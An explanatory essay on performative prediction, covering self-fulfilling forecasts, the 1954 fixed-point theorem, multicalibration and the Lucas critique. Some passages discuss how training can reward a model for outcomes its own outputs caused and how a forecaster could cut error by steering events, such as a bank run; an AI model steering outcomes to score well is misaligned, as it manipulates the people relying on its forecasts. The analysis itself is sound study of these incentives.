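# Can AI Systems Observe the World Without Already Changing It?

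## What would count as observing without changing anything?

A weather service's rain forecast has no influence on whether the rain falls, but when a navigation app forecasts a clear road, drivers turn onto it and fill it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced the machine learning term "performative prediction" for a prediction that influences the outcome it is about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a crowd driving home from a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, the app picks a small country road that looks faster, and so many drivers take it that it becomes the slower of the two. The app's estimate matched the traffic when it was calculated, but became wrong once drivers acted on it.

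In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described. He distinguished forecasts of social events from forecasts of natural ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, start their history of the subject with him. His distinction is a good first guess, but a rain forecast changes umbrella sales and harvest dates even though it doesn't change the rain. So we have to specify what might change. Usually that is the target, the quantity the model predicts, but it can also be the data people later use to judge or retrain the model.

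A predictive model is a program that estimates an unknown value from known ones, such as a borrower's chance of default from income and past payments. Developers gather training data, which are past cases where both the known values and the outcome are on record, and a learning procedure adjusts the model's numerical settings until its estimates fit those cases. Deployment is when someone starts using the model on new cases. Retraining means fitting it again on newer data.

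The standard theory of this procedure assumes that old and new cases come from one fixed source, which the model cannot affect. Mathematically, the source is a probability distribution, which gives the frequency of every combination of known values and outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it an "immutable data-generating process". If the assumption holds, a model that does well on a fair sample of past cases will do about as well on future ones, so a developer can measure its error before anyone relies on it.

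In practice, the data a model meets come to differ from the data it learned from, which is called distribution shift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses hospital examples to distinguish shifts with outside causes from shifts the model itself causes. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whether or not the hospital uses a model. A model that sorts patients by urgency can alter when patients arrive. A model that flags patients likely to return after discharge can lead staff to give them extra care, which changes the chance that patients with the same symptoms will return. These shifts may all look alike to a developer watching the error rate, and the routine response to all of them is to retrain the model. A separate theory covers the effects of retraining when the model itself causes the shift.

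### Four things the question can mean

Someone who says that an AI system merely observes could be making any of four claims:

- The output has no effect on the outcome.
- The output has an effect, but one too small to matter.
- The output has an effect, and the prediction already takes it into account.
- The output has an effect, and nothing in training rewards the system for it.

The later sections test each of these. People easily confuse them, and evidence that would support one is often irrelevant to another.

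Saying that a system has no effect is a claim about what would have happened if its output had been different. The system observes an outcome without acting on it if, with everything else held fixed, the chances of each possible result would be the same whatever the output. The rain forecast meets this condition because changing the forecast would not change the chance of rain.

Legal definitions use a looser test. The OECD defines an AI system partly by outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", and the European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) take it to mean that AI systems are "not passive". A system can therefore count as active in law because it affects its surroundings, even if it doesn't change the thing it predicts. The guidelines also exclude software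 that only describes data, such as a dashboard of past sales, even though a manager who reads the dashboard can change next month's sales by dropping a product.

Whether an effect is too small to matter depends on measurement and on the stakes. Researchers define sensitivity as how far the data can shift for a given change in the deployed model. At zero sensitivity the fixed-source assumption holds exactly, and close to zero it may be a fair approximation. But a system that directly affects few people can still have a visible overall effect. Google Research changed the Google Maps algorithm in ten large US cities to prefer alternative routes with similar travel times, and found that redirecting even a small fraction of trips measurably improved driving speeds citywide.

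A prediction can also account for its own effect. A navigation service that knows how many drivers follow its advice could, in principle, forecast the travel time on the country road after those drivers have turned onto it. The forecast would be accurate even though it changed the traffic, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a system has left the world unchanged.

The claim about reward concerns the training process. Suppose a video service trains a model to predict which video a visitor will click, then displays that video at the top of the page. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the prominent position makes a click more likely. If the service then counts the click as a success and adjusts the model, training partly rewards the model for clicks its own output caused. If the service instead fits the model once, on records from before anyone used it, the model's effects can't shape its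 training, because it hasn't had any yet. The model may still influence people a great deal after deployment.

### How an output reaches the world

An estimate cannot change its target if no person or machine ever uses it. The simplest way it can change its target is for people to read it and act on it. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) recounts how, in 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers off congested highways and through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until the town was congested too. Each driver chose to take the detour without an order from any authority.

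An institution may instead act on the output, even if the person concerned never sees it. Some US school districts estimate each high-school student's chance of graduating and spend extra resources on those with low scores. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the districts want this help to change the outcome, but that the change complicates training and evaluating the model, since a low-scoring student who graduates after getting help counts as a prediction error.

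A model's outputs also determine which data people collect. A bank that lends only to applicants with good scores learns whether those applicants repay, but not whether the ones it rejected would have. If the model wrongly gives low scores to a group of reliable people, the bank can't discover the error from its own records.

Finally, an output can enter later training data directly. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a web page and a developer collects that page to train the next model, the new model learns partly from the old one's output, even if no reader believed it.

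### Predictions that make themselves true or false

A self-fulfilling prediction makes its own outcome more likely, and a self-negating one makes it less likely. Fybish and Susnjak give a medical example of each. When a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. When a model predicts that a patient will probably return to hospital within weeks, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return. Judged by the records alone, the first prediction looks accurate and the second looks mistaken, even though the second may have helped the patient.

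The standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction, from Perdomo and colleagues, is a loan. A bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk. The higher rate makes default more likely because it raises the monthly payment. On a three-year loan of $10,000, the borrower pays about $313 a month at 8% a year and about $352 at 16%, nearly $40 more.

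Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 in 100 borrowers like this one default at the lower rate and 13 in 100 at the higher rate. A model trained on loans at the lower rate predicts 10. By charging the higher rate as a precaution, the bank has helped cause the defaults it feared, and the prediction is now too low. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest a possible fix: predicting default separately for each interest rate. The bank would then have a figure that accounts for the effect of its own pricing, but the borrower would still owe $352.

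Self-negating forecasts can be harder to repair. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a deliberately simple example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster publishes the probability of a large wave of infections. If it is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and the wave does not come. Otherwise, the government does nothing and the wave comes. Any probability the forecaster publishes will be wrong, so there is no fixed point (a prediction that matches the outcome it brings about).

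In that example, the forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing two forecasts, one for infections with distancing and one for infections without. Both remain correct after publication. The government still reads them and picks the action with the better forecast, so the forecaster gains accuracy without losing any influence over what happens.

### A telescope archive, a credit score and a chatbot

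Distant galaxies should be the easiest things to observe without changing them. In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) ran a model called AnomalyMatch over small images cut from the Hubble Space Telescope archive to find rare objects such as merging galaxies and gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of others behind them). According to ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026), this was the first systematic search of the archive for such anomalies, and it took two and a half days. The model's output could not alter a galaxy or an image already in the archive, so the search had no effect on what it observed.

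The model shapes the record of the sky, though it leaves the sky itself unchanged. O'Ryan and Gómez began with three example images, all of planet-forming disks seen edge-on. After each round of training, the model ranked unlabelled images by how anomalous they looked, and the user labelled more of the high-ranking ones for the next round. The training set grew to 1,400 images, of which 375 showed anomalies, including 178 mergers, which nobody had set out to find. For the final list, O'Ryan and Gómez inspected the 5,000 highest-scoring images in the archive, which contained 1,339 distinct objects after they removed duplicates. Of those, 163 were ordinary. This gives a rate of false alarms but not of misses, since nobody inspected the anomalies with low scores. The new gravitational lenses are only candidates until someone models them or makes follow-up observations, so the list may also help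 to decide where telescopes point next.

A credit score can change the repayment it predicts, and the size of the change depends on what the bank does with the score. If a researcher ran the same model on the same applicants and showed the scores to nobody, it would have no effect on repayment. This influence depends on how the model is used, so it cannot be determined by inspecting the program alone. It can also begin before the model has scored anyone, because customers who know a model is in use may change their payment patterns to suit it, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. They consider this harder to fix than the effect of the interest rate, because the patterns in the old records no longer indicate what they used to. Whether the model is rewarded for its influence depends on whether the bank retrains it on loans priced using its own scores.

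The chatbot asked who will win an election is the least settled of the three cases. Voters act on what chatbots tell them about candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes a Los Angeles Democrat who asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to vote strategically to keep a Republican out of the top two places in the mayoral primary. Claude first declined to say whom to vote for, then recommended the incumbent over another candidate. Such advice depends on a judgement about who can win, even if the chatbot doesn't state it. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, also reports chatbots recommending candidates. It would therefore be hard to argue that the answers have no effect.

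Chatbots' answers about elections may well have too small an effect to matter in most races. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in October 2026, in which 8% said they were using chatbots to get information about the election. If these people vote at the same rate as everyone else, and one in fifty of them switches between the two leading candidates because of an answer, all in the same direction, then 0.16% of voters move and the margin shifts by 0.32 percentage points. That would change the result only in a very close race, but very close races happen, and the share of people who ask could grow.

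To account for its own effect, a chatbot's election forecast would have to include an estimate of how many voters will read such answers and how they will react, by joining the likely winner, rallying to the loser or staying at home. If the developer scores the forecasts against the result and trains the chatbot on those scores, an answer that helped produce the result receives the same reward as one that predicted it without affecting it. The result cannot affect the chatbot's rewards if training ended before the campaign began.

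The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists are looking for ways to get more favourable answers from chatbots by publishing more material online in formats that chatbots use more readily, such as bullet points. The text chatbots use to answer questions about a race is therefore already changing because they read it, whether or not any voter has asked who will win.

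## Can a published prediction still come true?

Morgenstern thought a published prediction could not come true, at least in economics. According to *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), he worked out this view at Harvard, where a forecasting service looked for regular patterns in a set of charts called the ABC curves. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex to have such patterns. He also argued that, even if the forecaster had perfect data, a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

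To explain why, Morgenstern used the example of Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are about equally clever and try to guess each other's moves. If Moriarty expects Holmes to get off a train at one station, Holmes can foresee this and get off at another, but Moriarty can foresee that too, and so on without end. Morgenstern expected the problem to be worse in an economy, where far more than two people are guessing.

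The argument shows why forecasts tend to fail when forecasters ignore how readers will react to them. But a forecaster could try to allow for that reaction before publishing, so the argument doesn't show that every forecast must fail.

### The 1954 theorem

Two 1954 papers examined whether a public prediction can change what happens and still be right. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished a private prediction, which reaches nobody who could act on it, from a public one, which reaches people who could. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a forecast can draw voters to the likely winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the likely loser (an underdog effect).

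*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes a standard example, the price of wheat, from the philosopher Roger Buck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growers expect $8 a bushel and plant so much that the price will fall to $5. Suppose also that each dollar off the price they expect adds 50 cents to the price they get, because they plant less. An economist who tells nobody can correctly predict $5. If she publishes that figure and the growers believe it, they switch land to other crops, and the smaller harvest sells for $6.50. Morgenstern had this failure in mind. But if she publishes $6 and the growers believe it, they plant just enough to make the price $6.

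The response function, R, gives the outcome that results from each possible published prediction. In the wheat market, R(P) = 9 − P/2, where P is the published price. A published prediction comes true if it is a fixed point, meaning that R(P) = P, and here the only fixed point is P = 6.

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, a prediction that will come true after publication, if two conditions hold. The outcome must have finite lower and upper limits, and R must be continuous between them, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

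For a single quantity, a fixed point must exist if R is continuous. To prove this, rescale the outcome so that it lies between 0 and 1, and let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast p. Since no outcome is below 0 or above 1, g(0) cannot be negative and g(1) cannot be positive. If either is zero, that endpoint is a fixed point. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero somewhere in between, and at that point R(p) = p.

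Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the same proof as a drawing exercise. Any unbroken curve that joins the left edge of a square to the right edge, without leaving the square, must touch the square's diagonal. The diagonal contains every case where forecast and outcome agree, so the curve must pass through at least one of them. Brouwer's fixed point theorem gives the same result for several quantities at once, such as the prices of several crops.

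The proof doesn't depend on why people react or how strongly. As long as their response is continuous, Morgenstern's endless chain of reactions therefore doesn't by itself prevent a published prediction from coming true.

### When the response jumps

If an event's probability can jump when the published forecast changes slightly, there may be no forecast that matches it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a small example. An event has probability p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if the forecast is higher. Every forecast is therefore off by 0.01, so no single forecast comes true.

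The damage here is slight, since every forecast is off by just one percentage point. In the pandemic example, where the government imposes social distancing only if the forecast is above one half, every forecast misses by at least 50 points. In practice, the damage depends on how big the jump is and whether it moves the outcome across the diagonal.

Grunberg and Modigliani believed that real markets normally meet their conditions. Harel disagrees and collects several reasons to doubt that continuity holds. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so it cannot vary continuously. Newspapers round their poll figures, and readers round them further. Shops price goods at $39.99 because many customers balk at $40, which suggests a sudden drop in demand at that price.

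The objections about voters and rounding are correct, but they support a much weaker conclusion than the one Harel draws. Suppose voters respond smoothly to the forecast and the response has a fixed point, meaning a forecast that would produce the result it predicts. If the only complication is that votes come in whole numbers, that forecast will be wrong by at most half a vote, which is five percentage points in a town of ten voters and almost nothing in a city. Rounding the published figure also causes only a small error, as long as voters react mildly to small changes in it.

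Thresholds in decisions are a more serious problem. Perdomo points out that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed cut-off, so two almost identical forecasts can lead to very different treatment. People may also set out to prove a forecast wrong, which Harel calls a vicious reaction. Even a simple computer program can do this by reading a prediction of its own output, 0 or 1, and printing the other number.

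Øfsti and Østerberg (1982), in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, object that Simon's proof is not really mathematical, because its conclusion depends on assumptions about society. That seems an accurate description. Brouwer's theorem is not in doubt, but whether it applies to a given town or market depends on the people there.

### Three correct forecasts for one bank

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" with the story of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a version with a formula. A newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate p of the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use it to decide whether to take their money out, and the probability of a run becomes

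f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so at those values f(p) = p. The newspaper can therefore publish 10%, 60% or 90%, and any of them would be accurate. If it publishes 10%, most customers stay calm and the bank will probably survive, but if it publishes 90%, the bank will probably fail.

Suppose the newspaper starts with some other figure and repeatedly replaces it with the probability that the last forecast produced, while readers keep reacting in the same way. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining distance by roughly the slope of f there, which is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. A forecast one point away from 10% therefore produces a probability about 0.4 points away, and the next correction brings it closer still. A forecast one point away from 60% produces a probability about 1.2 points away, so each correction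 moves the forecast further from 60%.

| Corrections made | Starting at 59% | Starting at 61% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| 1 | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 62.7% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 67.0% |
| 20 | 13.5% | 85.8% |

The two starting forecasts differ by two points, and each is within a quarter of a point of the probability it produces. Even if a newspaper made only honest corrections, one starting forecast would lead to calm at the bank and the other to its probable failure.

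Accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the 10% forecast of a bank run to the 90% forecast. If it measures error as the square of the gap between its forecast and what happens (1 for a run, 0 for none), the average error is 0.09 for both. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can't safely rely on a forecast that differs from the probability it brings about. They add that fixed points "are not all one might care about", and would want a powerful system to choose good ones over bad ones, or ideally not to consider its influence at all.

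The wheat market has only one correct forecast because its growers react against the prediction. If a higher forecast always leads to a lower outcome, the response curve falls from left to right and can cross the rising diagonal only once. In a bank run, people do what they expect others to do, so the curve mostly rises and can cross several times. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls the first kind of people "hermits" and the second "trackers". The typical case is a traffic jam for hermits and a bank run for trackers. In his model, when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction can exist even where a correct private one doesn't, because the public forecast gives people something to coordinate on.

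### What the forecaster would have to know

The theorem proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. To solve R(P) = P, the forecaster has to know R. Grunberg and Modigliani argued that this adds little to the difficulty of forecasting. Anyone who can make a correct private prediction must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and should therefore be able to work out what they'll do after reading a forecast.

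The forecaster must also know how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera makes clear. In the wheat market, suppose half the growers ignore the economist and go on expecting $8. The response function becomes R(P) = 7 − P/4, and the correct public forecast drops from $6 to $5.60. If the economist publishes $6, wheat sells for $5.50. She could not have learned from prices before the first forecast how many growers would trust it.

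Small forecasting errors may not correct themselves either. Palacio-Vera cites Rothschild's 1964 extension of the theorem to a market where farmers plant before they know the price. Price swings die away under a perfect public forecast if the market meets certain stability conditions, but under an imperfect forecast the price never settles at its equilibrium. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

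Harel thinks some reactions to a prediction can't be known in advance, even in principle, because people invent things. He imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents a device that can. Harel concedes that inventions also falsify predictions that nobody reads, but here the published forecast gave the engineer a reason to build the device, which would hardly have been built otherwise. A response function drawn up before the forecast was published would not have included the device.

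### What a fulfilled prediction is evidence for

A prediction can come true without supporting the theory behind it. Kopec (2011) gives another bank example in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*. An economist's worthless theory implies that a healthy bank will soon collapse. After the economist publishes the prediction, customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. To judge whether the collapse supports the theory, Kopec compares how likely it was if the theory is true with how likely it was if the theory is false. If publication was enough to bring the bank down, the probability is 1 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the collapse is not evidence for or against the theory.

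When publishing a prediction only shifts the odds of the outcome, it can make that outcome stronger or weaker evidence for the hypothesis behind the prediction. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst supposes that A will vote for X and so predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, X wins with probability 3/4 when the analyst is right about A and 1/4 when the analyst is wrong, a ratio of 3. If the analyst announces the prediction and this makes B vote for X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, so the ratio falls to 2 and X's victory is weaker evidence that the analyst is right about A. Kopec gives other reactions that raise the ratio to 4 or lower it to 3/4, and at 3/4 X's victory is evidence against the analyst's hypothesis.

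Philosophers have also disagreed about which predictions count as "reflexive", their usual word for a prediction that affects its own truth. In 1963, Buck required that people believe the prediction and act on it, and that its truth depend on whether anyone published it. Later writers dropped the requirement of belief. Harel restores it, using a counterexample to the looser definition. A scholar predicts how many articles will appear in a group of journals, and the number would be one too high if the scholar didn't publish the prediction as an article in one of them. Publishing it makes the prediction true, although no one has believed it.

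Harel wants a theory of how people react to beliefs, so it makes sense for him to exclude this case. It would be a mistake to exclude it when studying machine learning models, because a model's output can also affect later data without anyone believing that output.

Harel also objects that Buck's test depends on what would have happened without publication, which nobody can observe. He proposes instead comparing a theory's predictions before people believed it with its predictions afterwards. Researchers can make this comparison, but it can't separate the effect of belief from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. A theory of wheat prices might start to fail because growers have read it or because there is a drought.

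### Accuracy without continuity

Perdomo returned to the 1954 question with methods from machine learning, and showed that a forecaster can achieve a kind of accuracy called calibration without knowing the response function or assuming that it is continuous. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the outcome occurs in about 70% of the cases where the forecaster gives it a 70% chance. Multicalibration requires the same within many groups of cases, such as smokers or people over 60. Formally, the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) must be close to zero for every test c in a chosen collection, where x is the known facts about a case, p is the prediction and y is the outcome. If the collection contains only the constant test c = 1, the average prediction only has to be close to the average outcome.

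The forecaster learns by making predictions one at a time and observing the outcomes. One method that Perdomo uses is the K29 algorithm. For each possible prediction for the next case, it adds up the errors made so far, giving more weight to similar cases with similar predictions. It then publishes a prediction for which this sum is zero, or an extreme value of 0 or 1 if the sum has the appropriate sign there. The intermediate value theorem, also used in 1954, guarantees that one of these options is available. Here the theorem is applied to the forecaster's weighted sum of past errors, which is continuous, so the public's response can change abruptly.

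After n rounds the forecaster has n prediction rules, and the final predictor picks one of them at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. This is the same rate as in ordinary learning, where predictions don't affect what they predict.

Choosing the forecast at random gets around the jump. In Perdomo's example with no fixed point, the predictor can publish 0.5 half the time and 0.502 the other half. The event then has probability 0.51 after the first forecast and 0.492 after the second, so the average forecast and the average probability are both 0.501. Each forecast is still off by 0.01, but the errors cancel in any test that treats 0.5 and 0.502 almost alike.

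The guarantee requires outcomes within a bounded range, a forecaster who can make many predictions and see the results, and a public that keeps responding to predictions in the same way. Predictions may affect outcomes but not the facts used to make them, so the guarantee doesn't cover bank customers who change their payment habits to improve their scores. Each outcome must also depend only on the facts and the prediction for that case. A driver's travel time breaks this condition if it depends on what the app told thousands of other drivers.

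Where the conditions hold, the data look as if the outcomes had been drawn at random from the predictor's probabilities. Perdomo observes that someone who saw only these data might conclude that the predictor was very good and had no influence. For yes-or-no outcomes, such a predictor is also performatively stable, so retraining on the data it produces would give no reason to replace it.

It can still be the worst predictor available. In the same example, forecasts close to 0.5 keep the event's probability close to 0.5, and the average squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any predictor could have. A forecast of 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time, and a forecast of 1 would make it happen 99% of the time, so either would have an average squared error of 0.01. The forecaster could therefore cut the error by a factor of 25 by steering, which means changing what happens.

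The pandemic example illustrates the drawback. Suppose a forecaster covers many regions whose governments all follow the same rule, and tosses a coin for each region to decide whether to publish 50% or 50.1%. Regions given 50% do nothing and have a wave of infections, while those given 50.1% impose distancing and avoid one. About half the regions have a wave, as predicted, but the coin tosses determined which ones.

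Steering towards lower error would not reliably help, because error does not measure whether an outcome is good. If the event in Perdomo's example is a student dropping out, forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally accurate, but one keeps nearly every student in school and the other drives nearly every student out. Perdomo notes that designers can instead use a measure that scores the outcome itself, such as one that penalises every dropout. Training on that measure would favour whichever forecast kept the most students in school, whether or not it was accurate.

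## Why do patterns in past data fail when someone acts on them? The Lucas critique

A pattern in past data can stop holding when someone acts on it, even if nobody publishes a forecast. For example, nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the Kentucky vault where the US government keeps much of its gold. An analyst who compared yearly spending on guards with the yearly number of robberies would find no robberies at any level of spending, and might advise the government to dismiss the guards. The records are accurate, but the guards deter robbers, who would reconsider if the guards left, so the advice would be bad even if the government kept it secret.

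Economists call this kind of mistake the Lucas critique, after the American economist Robert Lucas. In the early 1970s, economists compared policies by simulating them on large sets of equations fitted to past data. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that these models could forecast the next few quarters well and still provide "no useful information" about what a different policy would do.

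### Equations that summarise decisions

Lucas assumes that a model's equations summarise people's decision rules. For example, an equation linking household spending to income describes how households decide what to spend. He also assumes that households decide as well as they can in their situation.

People's best decisions depend on what they expect. A household will spend more of an extra $1,000 if it expects the same sum every year than if it expects the money only once. In the model Lucas takes from Milton Friedman and John Muth, households spend a fixed share of their expected long-run income. They estimate that income from a weighted average of past incomes, and the best weights depend on how income usually changes. If most past changes were temporary, households should give the latest one little weight.

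People form expectations about policy, so a new policy can change their decision rule and with it the equation. Suppose the government announces a permanent payment of $1,000 a year, and households spend 90% of their expected long-run income. If they believe the announcement, they raise their spending by $900 at once. The old equation predicts a gradual rise, as the payment enters the average of past incomes year by year. If households discount next year's income by 5%, and each past year counts 60% as much as the year after it, the equation predicts only $387 of extra spending in the first year and $592 in the second. The forecast eventually approaches $900 for a constant payment, but Lucas shows that it can stay wrong forever if the payment grows every year.

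Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well, but attributed this to how forecasters maintained them. They re-estimated equations often and made little use of data from before 1947. If an equation had recently erred in one direction, they shifted it by the average error. These practices keep forecasts close to the data while behaviour changes slowly, but forecasters can't use them to predict the effects of an untried policy, because there are no recent errors under that policy to learn from.

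### A trade-off that disappears

Lucas's main target was the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found, in British records going back to 1861, that wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Many economists came to treat the pattern as a trade-off in which a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting higher inflation. Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment.

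Lucas's model gives a reason. A firm sees the price of its own product rise but can't immediately tell whether customers want more of that product or all prices are rising. If it thinks demand has grown, it produces more. A small version with invented numbers, which assumes that firms hire more people to do so, is

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ),

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected, all in per cent. When people expect inflation correctly, unemployment is 5%.

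Suppose that for many years inflation varies between 0% and 4%, and people expect 2%. Unemployment is 6% when inflation is 0%, and 4% when inflation is 4%. An economist plots unemployment (u) against inflation (π) and finds that every point lies on the line u = 6 − 0.5π. The central bank concludes that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%, so it raises inflation to 6%. People notice, and each year they raise their expectations by half of the remaining gap to actual inflation.

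| Year of new policy | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment predicted by the old line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 6% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 6% | 3% | 4.75% |
| 10 | 5.99% | 6% | 3% | 5% |

In the first year the policy works as the economist predicted, which might persuade the bank to continue. By the tenth year, unemployment is back at 5% and inflation is three times its old average. If inflation then varies between 4% and 8% while people expect 6%, a new straight line appears in the data, u = 8 − 0.5π. This line is as reliable as the old one, and the bank could make the same mistake again.

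The slope can change too. Firms in Lucas's model attribute a share s = τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any surprise in their own price to demand for their own product. Here τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general level, and σ² measures how much the general level varies around what people expected. With τ² = 4 and σ² = 1, the share is 80%. If erratic policy raises σ² to 16, firms learn that a rise in their own price usually means inflation. The share falls to 20%, and the same surprise has a quarter of its former effect on output.

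A more elaborate equation doesn't necessarily help. Economists often added past inflation to the Phillips curve to capture delayed effects, then simulated a permanent rise in inflation to see whether unemployment would stay lower. Suppose that, under the old policy, half of any rise in inflation usually carried over into the next year, and people knew this. The fitted equation would then imply that permanently raising inflation by one point lowers unemployment by a quarter of a point forever. In the model that generated the data, the permanent effect is zero, because people would learn that inflation no longer fell back. Most of the major models had contradicted Phelps and Friedman in simulations of this kind, but Lucas considered those tests irrelevant.

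### Frisch, Haavelmo and Marschak

Lucas claimed little originality for the critique, and economists had made much of the argument decades earlier. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum for the League of Nations about the equations Jan Tinbergen had fitted to business-cycle data. Hendry and Morgan (1995) published it in *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. Frisch thought Tinbergen's work was very important but denied that it tested theories of the business cycle, because a curve fitted to statistics may not be the relation the theory describes. He called a relation autonomous if it stays the same when other things change, as *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* summarises the idea.

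Trygve Haavelmo developed the idea in 1944 with the example of a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure exactly how the position of the accelerator pedal relates to the car's top speed, and use the result to control the car. But the driver learns nothing about the engine from this relation, which may fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo put the Harvard ABC curves, the charts that Morgenstern had distrusted, in the same category.

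His banking example is closer to Lucas's critique. In Haavelmo's model, an interest rate above its normal level pushes prices down. Suppose the banks raise the rate whenever lending outruns saving, which is also when prices are rising. In the records, interest rates and prices will rise together, and a reader might conclude that higher rates raise prices. The correlation has the wrong sign because it reflects the banks' rule, and it would no longer hold if they adopted a different rule, even if nobody's expectations changed.

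In 1953, Jacob Marschak asked when an economist needs to know the underlying relations. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) explains his answer. If a government has tried a policy before, and the economist can allow for other changes since then, the economist can forecast its effect from what happened last time. A tax on a good that has never been taxed has no earlier case to use. Marschak's solution was to estimate separately how buyers and sellers respond to prices, which have varied in the past, and then put the tax between the price buyers pay and the price sellers receive. This works because buyers respond to a tax as they would to any other price rise. If a policy changes something that has never varied, and the economist can't link it to anything that has, the economist can't forecast the policy's effect from past data.

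Heckman credits Lucas with bringing Marschak's analysis up to date by including expectations and decisions under uncertainty.

### Looking for something that stays the same

The standard models that Lucas criticised have the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ).

Here y describes the state of the economy, x the policy settings and ε random shocks, while θ is a set of fixed numbers that describe behaviour. Lucas replaces θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that generates the policy settings. Economists then have to estimate how behaviour changes with the rule. They usually model what people want and what firms can produce, assume that these "deep" parameters don't depend on policy, and work out the best decisions under each rule.

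Lucas's example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment shows how this works. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by treating each one as permanent. But a government that wants to end a recession offers a temporary credit, so that firms hurry to buy while it lasts. In Lucas's model, the extra investment when a credit begins is proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ),

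where r is the cost of capital, δ is the share of equipment that wears out each year, p is the chance that an existing credit will continue next year and q is the chance that a new one will start. Lucas sets r at 0.14 and δ at 0.15. For a credit that almost never comes but is permanent once it does, p is 1, q is 0 and the expression equals 0.29. For a credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five years without it, p is 0, q is 0.2 and the expression equals 1.31. The temporary credit therefore has about 4.5 times the effect that the permanent one would have.

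The calculation assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a smaller ratio with more realistic delays. It also assumes that firms know p and q. The actual US credit was new in 1962, and Lucas doubted that anyone could work out what rule firms thought the government was following. He concluded that economists can forecast responses only to rules that people know and understand, so policymakers who want to predict citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence". Unannounced decisions may still turn out well, but nobody can calculate their effects in advance.

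Economists soon began to revise their models along these lines. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* kept existing models, including one from the St. Louis Federal Reserve, but let people's expectations adjust to each simulated policy. Other economists built new models from preferences and technology.

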